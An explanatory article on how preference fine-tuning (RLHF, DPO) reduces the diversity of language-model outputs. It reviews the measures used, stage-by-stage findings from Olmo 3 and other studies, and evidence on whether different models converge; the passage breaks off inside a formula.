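# Why preference fine-tuning pulls model outputs toward the median, and whether that matters for alignment

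## What is preference fine-tuning, and what could a pull toward the median mean?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect judgments about which of several answers is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The judgments come from hired raters or from models used in their place. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a simpler one is direct preference optimization (DPO). According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this stage has been all but necessary for releasing a good model since late 2023.

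Tuned models usually give better answers than untuned ones, but critics complain that the answers are also more uniform, with prose in a recognisable house style or poems that drift into rhyme when the user didn't ask for it. This problem is usually called "mode collapse", meaning that a model's answers concentrate on one or a few of the many acceptable ones. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, suggests why it is easy to overlook. Tuning visibly improves the answer a user gets by default, while the missing variety shows only to someone who compares many outputs.

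People also describe it as a pull toward the median, or the average. That phrase can mean several things, some of them harmless. Which of them is true matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because preference fine-tuning is one of the main ways to do that.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large amount of text. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt and writes by sampling from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave one the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order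 and the calendar for 2009. A tuned model replied in two sentences, giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

The standard recipe for turning a base model into one that follows instructions comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team started with the base model GPT-3 and worked with about 40 contractors. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the model learned to imitate them.

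Next, the contractors ranked the model's answers instead of writing their own. Each ranking covered four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.

The link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a general formula for contests between pairs. If two answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

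P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If two responses have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A response with a reward 1 point higher is preferred 73% of the time, and one with a reward 3 points higher 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). Adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards.

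Each answer is rewarded separately, so the reward itself doesn't favour variety. Ten copies of a good answer get the same total reward as ten different answers of equal quality. Each reward is also a single number, even when the raters behind it have different tastes.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities toward answers with high scores. Pushed far enough, this process exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. The tuned model π is the one that maximises

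average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence in this expression is the average, over answers drawn from the tuned model, of log[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. A smaller β lets the tuned model move further from the reference model to increase reward. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers. No other term in the objective could preserve variety.

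In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the largest tuned model's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons.

DPO reaches the same objective by a shortcut. For any given reward and β the objective has an exact solution, which scales each answer's probability under the reference model up or down according to its reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned that relation round. An answer's reward equals β × log[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)], plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so cancels out of any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the probabilities of the two models:

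loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]. Developers can then train directly on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The preferences are still in there, and so is the reference model.

Two other kinds of reward are now used alongside rater preferences. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or the known answer to a sum, so it depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether anyone likes it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a rubric reward, which replaces an overall preference with explicit standards. A judge model checks the answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets.

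Current training recipes combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with gains at each stage. If a finished assistant gives uniform answers, the uniformity may therefore come from imitation, preferences or automatic checks, and comparing the assistant with its base model cannot show which.

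### Three claims in one phrase

The talk of a pull toward the median runs together three claims:

- The spread narrows: answers to the same prompt differ less from each other after tuning.
- It narrows toward typical answers, those to which the base model already gave high probability.
- The best answers are lost: the tuned model no longer gives, or very seldom gives, the finest answers that the base model could produce.

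None of them implies the next. A model tuned to answer every request in rhymed Latin would have a narrow spread, but its answers would be atypical. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France has narrowed onto the typical answer and lost nothing, because that answer is also the best one. A model can even lose its best answers and still improve for most users. As a hypothetical example, suppose a base model and its tuned version each answer a prompt ten times, and an expert scores every answer from 1 to 10.

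| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 8, 10 | 7 (eight times), 8 (twice) |
| Mean (sum divided by ten) | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Median (middle of the ordered list) | 5.5 | 7 |
| Mode (most frequent score) | 6 | 7 |
| Best | 10 | 8 |

After tuning, the mean, median and mode scores all rise, but the best score falls. The tuned model's typical answer scores 7, higher than eight of the ten answers from before tuning, so a pull toward the median need not make answers mediocre.

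Whether the change is an improvement depends on how someone uses the model. A user who asks once can expect a score of 7.2 from the tuned model, compared with 5.5 from the untuned one. A user who asks repeatedly and keeps the best answer, a procedure called best-of-n, can do better with the untuned model, provided they can recognise a 10. If both models keep giving answers at the frequencies in the table, the tuned model is still slightly ahead after three answers, with an expected best score of 7.5 against 7.4. After four it is behind, 7.6 against 7.8, and the gap widens with more answers.

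The scores in the table measure quality, whereas "typical" refers to probability. Common answers can be excellent and rare ones dreadful, and the table doesn't show which answers were common in the base model. For many prompts, the answers also have no natural order, so they have no median. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4%, and dozens of rarer images made up the rest (some responses offered more than one). The river is the mode of this collection, but there is no median because the images can't be put in order. "Pull toward the mode" would be a more accurate phrase for most of the research. A literal median does appear in one case, when raters with opposed tastes in effect vote on answers along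 a scale.

"Lost" is ambiguous as well. An excellent answer that came up once in ten draws may have vanished, or it may now come up once in a thousand. For someone who draws ten answers, the chance of seeing it at least once falls from 65% to 1%, so it has practically vanished. Someone who draws ten thousand will almost certainly still find it. On tasks with checkable answers, researchers track this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, tuning made correct answers more reliable but hardly increased the share of problems solved within 16 attempts. The Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of the problems on the first attempt and a tuned version solved 93%, but with 16 attempts every model tested solved between 94% and 97%.

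### Which variety, and how to measure it

Diversity can refer to one model's answers to one prompt, to its answers across prompts, or to the answers of different models. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) measured the first two in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. To measure diversity within a prompt, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, measured the diversity of each set of 16, and averaged the results. To measure diversity across prompts, they took one answer to each prompt and measured the diversity of that pool. Low diversity across prompts means that a model answers in a similar manner whatever the question.

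Researchers compare answers across models to see whether a user who switches assistants gets anything new. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which covers 23 models and 13 languages, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. Switching models therefore brought more variety than asking the same one again. A society where everyone consults one narrow model is in a different position from one where people consult many narrow models that differ from each other, so findings about one kind of diversity do not carry over to another. Unless qualified, "diversity" here means diversity among one model's answers to one prompt.

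Most studies measure the diversity of a model's answers by embedding distance. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Researchers compute the similarity of each pair of answers, which is 1 for answers the embedding model cannot distinguish and near 0 for unrelated ones, and subtract the average from 1. The result is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because two answers to the same question share a subject and a vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues checked pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. A similarity of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that two answers repeat the same idea.

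Averaging over pairs also combines properties that one might want to measure separately. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, distinguish variety (how many kinds of text there are), balance (how evenly the texts are spread over the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are from each other). They tested 21 measures by changing one of the three at a time in the data. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three.

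The Vendi score turns the same similarities into a count. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where an "effective number of species" discounts species that are rare. They arrange the similarities between n answers in an n-by-n table, divide it by n, and take its eigenvalues λ, a set of non-negative numbers that sum to one and record how the answers divide among independent directions. The score is

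Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score equals 1 when all the answers are identical and n, the number of answers, when they have nothing in common. If those of the ten invented answers above with equal scores were word-for-word the same and all others were wholly unlike, the Vendi score would drop from 6.3 distinct answers before tuning to 1.6 after. In a real experiment, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt. The base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories and two tuned models produced about 2.6 each, although a judge model preferred the tuned stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

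Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) computes it as the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. The inverse of this probability is the number of equally likely answers that would collide just as often. In the invented example, under the same assumption, collision probability rises from 0.18 to 0.68, so the number of equally likely answers falls from 5.6 to 1.5. These counts are lower than the Vendi scores because squaring gives common answers more weight. For longer texts, which almost never match exactly, a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the exact match.

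Skobelev and colleagues also divide the model's collision probability by that of a target, such as the answers of real survey respondents. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the people it should resemble, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do. Unlike the other measures, this ratio includes a standard for how much variety there should be.

All of these measures treat the loss of a mistake the same as the loss of an insight. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues address this by measuring embedding distance twice, once across all answers and once across only the correct ones. If diversity falls across all answers but not among the correct ones, tuning has removed errors. If it falls among the correct ones too, the model has also lost some of the different ways of being right.

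## How much variety do models lose, and at which stage of training?

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse owes much to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post by a researcher writing as janus. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with a tuned model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had not trained with RLHF. When asked "are bugs real?", the base model gave widely varied replies, while the tuned model almost always replied that there was no one answer to the question. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97.

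Sampling settings did not explain the difference. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Raising it to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the answers became incoherent before they became usefully varied. When janus rewrote sentences in the middle of an answer and let the model continue, the text usually drifted back to much the same ending, sometimes word for word.

The post's original title blamed RLHF. janus added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had used another method. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from March 2023, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on samples that people had rated highly. That is a form of SFT, although the samples were chosen using human preferences.

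The reply also covered text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. In that model, the peak at 97 on janus's first prompt disappeared. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently give more varied answers than the tuned ones. The reply suggested that RLHF might reduce variety less than SFT because it includes a KL penalty, absent from ordinary SFT, that keeps the model close to its starting point.

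This evidence was thin, since it came from a handful of prompts and from models whose training OpenAI had not described in detail. A commenter also objected to measuring variety by the model's uncertainty about the next token. A model can be uncertain about every token and still produce the same story. In an example from janus's post, an OpenAI model over-trained to produce positive text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The commenter had also found it much harder to get varied poetry from text-davinci-003 than from text-davinci-002.

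### RLHF compared with SFT

Settling the dispute requires models that differ in only one stage of training. Kirk and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to summarise Reddit posts. They applied SFT, then RLHF, and compared the summaries from each stage. For each set of 16 summaries, they counted distinct word sequences, measured embedding distance, and used a classifier to check how much the summaries contradicted or implied one another.

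The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less diverse in wording and in embedding distance. The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference. The same pattern appeared in several sizes of OPT, another model family.

The loss across different posts was much smaller. The researchers also tried best-of-16, which uses the reward model to choose among 16 of the SFT model's summaries without any reinforcement learning. The chosen summaries were at least as diverse across posts as the SFT model's, measured by wording and embedding distance. The reward model's scores alone therefore cannot explain the loss across posts, and some of it must come from reinforcement learning on those scores.

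Kirk and colleagues then tested whether a stronger KL penalty would preserve variety, as its designers intended. Raising the penalty's weight, β, made the summaries worse, as expected, but also less diverse. This counts against the 2023 reply's suggestion that the penalty protects RLHF models from collapse.

For instruction following, where the prompts are general requests, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity in their initial experiments. They suspected the measures were at fault, because these suit outputs of about a sentence, while instruction-following answers are much longer and RLHF lengthens them further. The SFT model may also have had little diversity for RLHF to remove. It was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model, and those answers may already have been uniform.

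The study doesn't measure the base model's diversity, so it shows how much diversity RLHF removed after SFT but not how much SFT had already removed.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues filled that gap with Olmo 3, whose developers released the model as it stood after each stage of training. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, which included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. For each prompt they drew 16 answers. The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model:

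- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed.
- Instruct answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

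The table shows how much the average embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average. For Think, the researchers removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

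Think and Instruct each finished with about a third of the base model's diversity. Nearly all of Think's loss occurred during SFT, whereas Instruct still had 62 points after SFT and lost 23 of them during DPO. On some tasks, diversity changed in the opposite direction from the average. On school mathematics problems, DPO increased the diversity of Instruct's answers, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by more than DPO had added.

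The models lost more variety in content than in wording. On story prompts, Think's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Part of that rise may only mean that the tuned model repeats itself less within a story, since base models are prone to loops. Even so, a reader who compares the wording of a few answers could miss the narrowing in content.

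These figures do not show that SFT narrows models more than preference fine-tuning does, for three reasons.

Most importantly, the SFT answers came largely from models that had already been tuned. A model that imitates two tuned teachers will pick up whatever uniformity their tuning gave them, so some of the loss listed under SFT in the table may have come from preference fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of the teachers.

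The developers also started Instruct from Think after SFT, rather than from the base model. By then, 62% of the diversity had been lost. After they trained it on the broader data, the loss was 38%, as shown in the table, so this second round of SFT increased diversity. Karouzos and colleagues report that it recovered a median of 40% of what Think had lost.

The order of the stages matters too. Think had little variety left to lose when DPO began, while Instruct had much more, so DPO's small effect on Think is weak evidence of what it would do to a model that had kept its variety.

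RL-Zero's 93% should also be interpreted with caution, because training changed these models less overall and mostly didn't make them good assistants. They solved 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, about as many as the base model and far fewer than Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering had made Think's answers uniform. They suppressed the reasoning, found that diversity did not recover, and concluded that the narrowing must lie in the model's weights. Their results support this for most tasks but not for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, and for news articles it more than doubled. Quality also fell. The share of news summaries that a judge preferred to the reference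 summary dropped from 98% to 50%, so some of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

In other model families too, no single stage is always responsible for the loss of variety. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, while models from the older OLMo 2 family wrote stories. SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the 13-billion-parameter model SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked for one-word answers to 96 prompts and found that most of the narrowing happened during SFT in two Olmo 3 models and in Tülu 3, another openly documented model. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little. However, the base models in that study were only continuing text, so part of the change at SFT came from learning to answer at all.

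The evidence suggests that tuning as a whole removes much of a model's variety. In several experiments, preference fine-tuning causes some of that loss, but how much depends on the model and on the effects of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before it.

### Did tuning remove only bad answers?

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. To estimate how much of the loss came from mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues separately measured diversity among correct answers on six tasks with automatic checks.

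The paper reports that 83% of the loss of variety persisted among correct answers on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38% did on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Its published averages imply higher shares. On MBPP, Think's embedding distance fell by 0.202 among all answers and by 0.132 among correct ones, so 65% of the loss persisted. The figures may differ because the two calculations average over problems or models differently.

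| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers, as reported | Share implied by the published averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | about 10% |

Either way, the answer varies greatly by task. On HumanEval nearly all the lost variety was error, and on IFEval very little was.

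On IFEval, though, an answer counts as correct if it obeys the instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, even if it is dull or badly written. The high share therefore doesn't prove that tuning removed good answers. On programming tasks, diversity among correct answers can be measured only where a model solves a problem at least twice. The base model did so on fewer problems, presumably easier ones, than the tuned models did. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the comparison understates how much variety the tuned models lost.

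Stories have no correct answer, so a judge assessed their quality. Most of the drop from 6.9 to about 2.6 distinct stories per 16 happened during SFT, as did most of the gain in quality. After SFT alone, Think produced the equivalent of 2.9 distinct stories and won 96.8% of comparisons with the base model, while Instruct produced 3.2 and won 93.1%. Later stages reduced variety slightly further and raised win rates above 97%. However, the judge compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not penalize a model for repeating much the same story across samples.

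Some of the largest losses of variety were on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes disputed topics, both Think and Instruct lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance. According to the classifier, Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of views or just inconsistency. They also could not tell which views had disappeared, because embedding distance measures only how similar answers are.

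In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) take a more favourable view of such losses, arguing that a tuned model combines in one long answer the content that a base model spreads over several short ones. They compared the base model Llama 2 with its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, on 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the controversial questions, the average answer grew from 37 words to 412 with tuning. The average word overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means they use exactly the same words.

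To check whether tuning had removed anything useful, the researchers asked GPT-4 how much of each base answer's content a tuned answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with content missing from the tuned one tended to be unhelpful. The researchers also classified each answer to the controversial questions as yes, no, both or other. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the tuned model's presented both. Repeated answers from the tuned model would be similar, but each would cover more ground than a typical base answer.

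Lake and colleagues also found that the base model could imitate the tuned one without further training. They gave it example answers from the tuned model and a summary of the answer they wanted. The best of five attempts resembled the tuned model's answer almost as closely as two tuned answers resembled each other. On the open-ended requests, the word overlaps were 0.33 and 0.34. This fits the view that tuning mostly selects from what a base model can already produce.

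Their explanation works well for advice but much less well for stories, since one story cannot contain five alternatives. Presenting both sides also isn't always good. The controversial questions included whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a model that treats every such question as open repeats the failure janus found with "are bugs real?". The study had only five answers per question from each base model, so it could hardly detect the loss of an excellent answer that appears once in a hundred attempts.

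In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) included quality in their measure of diversity. They wrote 108 programming prompts that specified the form of the input but not what the program should do, and drew 32 programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and counted two valid programs as different if their outputs differed on at least one test. They called the resulting score effective semantic diversity and used it to compare base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of Llama models.

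The preference-tuned models were less diverse than both the base and the SFT models when measured by embedding distance, but more diverse than both when measured by effective semantic diversity. Among valid programs alone, however, they produced more duplicates than the SFT models.

A hypothetical example shows how these results are compatible. Suppose 10 of a base model's 32 programs run, and all 10 behave differently, while 30 of a tuned model's 32 programs run but form 15 pairs that behave identically. The tuned model's output is more repetitive, but it is more useful to someone who wants 32 attempts because it includes 15 distinct working programs rather than 10.

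Shypula and colleagues found the same contrast in stories, but their story score weights quality heavily because it multiplies a judge's quality ratings of two stories by how different the stories are. If both ratings rise from 0.4 to 0.8 while the difference falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the score rises from 0.13 to 0.19, although the stories have become far more alike. The validity test for programs has a related limit. It checks only whether a program runs, so it can show that tuning produces more distinct usable programs, but not how tuning affects the best ones.

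### Does imitation have to narrow the range?

If SFT removed variety in Olmo 3 because the teachers were uniform, SFT on varied human answers should not have the same effect. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with their collision ratio, which is 1 when a model varies as much as the people it imitates and higher when it varies less.

They first showed mathematically that SFT has no built-in direction. Let p be the human probabilities of the possible answers and q the model's after training. Because q depends on which examples the training happened to include, it differs from one training run to the next. Let b be its average error, the mean of q minus p. The expected difference in collision probability is then

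average C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + Σ b² + 2 Σ p × b

where C is collision probability and the sums run over the possible answers. Variance and squared error are never negative, so they push toward uniformity. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and half of the training runs give a model that splits 70 to 30 while the other half give one that splits 30 to 70. The models are right on average, yet each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50.

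The last term can be negative and outweigh the others. If people split 90 to 10 and every run gives a model that splits 70 to 30, the squared error adds 0.08 and the last term subtracts 0.32. The model's collision probability is therefore 0.58, compared with 0.82 for people, so the model is too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on the size of the gap:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

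The KL divergence here measures how far the model is from the human answers, not from a reference model. If it is 0.01, the model's collision probability can differ from the humans' by at most 0.1. A model that closely matches the distribution of human answers must therefore have similar variety.

The researchers gave four small, already tuned models further SFT on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a question. Before this training, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. A small amount of training made Qwen3.5-2B worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

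A second experiment used people's solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of the programs. Before training, two models were more varied than the human programmers and two were less varied, with ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. Training on the human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1.

These results suggest that SFT passes on the variety of its examples when there are enough of them, even to a model that earlier tuning has made uniform. But the survey models chose from a fixed list of answers, and the training examples came from the same population and kind of task as the test. A general assistant has to answer requests for which no one has collected thousands of varied human replies.

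*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from SFT on a fairly small dataset of teachers' comments about student essays. The model learned to ask questions as teachers do, but it asked them too often, in 41.5% of its comments compared with 27% of the teachers'. Within every type of comment, it used fewer distinct words than the teachers did, and it repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often.

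## Do different models converge on the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single model repeats itself and that models from different companies give similar answers to open-ended requests. If so, a user who finds one model repetitive often won't get more variety by switching to another.

The Infinity-Chat dataset contains 26,070 requests with many acceptable answers, such as stories, slogans and advice, drawn from a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers took 100 of these prompts, sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, and compared the answers by embedding similarity.

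In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models even shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases.

The paper's main example is a set of 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models. On a two-dimensional plot of their embeddings, the metaphors formed "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

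### How many ideas did the models have?

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this illustration against the collection of answers described earlier, from 15 mostly newer models, and against 2,150 time metaphors that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the models in their study.

A two-dimensional plot of the shared answers kept less than a fifth of the variation in their embeddings. Clustering methods that used more of that information found four, five or more than 40 clusters. Because these counts differ so much, the number of clusters is not a reliable measure of the number of ideas.

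The researchers therefore had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the shared answers, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving in 3.3%. In the newer models' answers, a river appeared in 80.5%. Jiang and colleagues were right that one image dominates but wrong about the second cluster.

The newer models' rarer images also came largely from a few models that replied with a list of metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. But time was an unusually favourable example, because it produced more repetitive answers within a model than any of the other eleven topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

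### Similar compared with what?

A similarity score means little without a baseline. Suppose two chatbots, asked to name a fruit, give the same answer 30% of the time. If two people agree 40% of the time, because so many say "apple", the chatbots' answers are more varied than people's. If two people agree only 5% of the time, the chatbots agree six times as often. Using answers to different questions as the baseline, such as "name a fruit" and "name a country", would make 30% look like striking agreement because those answers never match.

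Jiang and colleagues used the first kind of baseline, comparing their scores with those of randomly paired answers. These pairs, nearly all of which answered different prompts, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher, since Schaeffer and colleagues showed that even those with different ideas typically score about 0.7.

Such pairs often pass the stricter threshold of 0.8 as well. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% scored above 0.8 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 32% did when a clustering algorithm sorted them. Two metaphors can therefore score above 0.8 even if one is about a river and the other is about a thief.

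Part of the effect remains under this stricter test. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

However, the 61.2% comes from pairs of answers by the same model. For pairs from different models, the lowest reported average is 0.71, which is about the median for answers with different ideas. The surviving effect is therefore better evidence that a model repeats itself than that different models give similar answers.

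Another of the original measurements has a similar problem. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. If each model's answers formed a separate group, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 independent human writers.

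For the worry about culture, the comparison with human answers matters most, because "time is a river" is also one of the oldest human metaphors. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a three-prompt pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them as a baseline.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* includes a human baseline, taken from a collection of answers that volunteers wrote in 13 languages. Two people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 scored above the human average. The other eight pairs each included at least one of two very small models that often wrote incoherently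 outside English.

This is the best evidence here that different models converge more than different people do, although the gap of 0.093 is much smaller than Jiang and colleagues' baseline suggests. Length may account for some of the gap, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers, but the researchers did not repeat that check for answers from different models.

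Embedding similarity is also only a rough measure of the similarity readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form, which includes length, lists and headings. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning (1 would be a perfect match) and only 0.14 with the ratings of form. Comparing the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation with the ratings of meaning to 0.61.

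The researchers then compared 18 models on 25 measures. Answers from different models were 1.7 times as far apart as answers from the same model when measured by embedding, and nearly five times as far apart when measured by how they opened. The models therefore tended to say similar things in recognisably different ways.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, even though their embedding similarity, which reflects general meaning, rose. So whether models are converging depends partly on whether one measures the general meaning of their answers or the detailed content, wording and layout.

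### Do models make the same mistakes?

On questions with known answers, researchers can check without embeddings whether two models choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with published results from two multiple-choice leaderboards. The table shows how often two models agreed when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
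|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were both more accurate. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face, accuracy was associated with the smallest increase, about 5 points, compared with 6.6 for a shared company and 7.6 for a shared architecture.

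Some of the agreement probably comes from connections that the companies have not disclosed. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether mistakes become more alike as models improve. Raw agreement cannot answer this, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of the questions. The researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Their measure, which they call CAPA, is

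κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. To calculate chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If every question has m options, then

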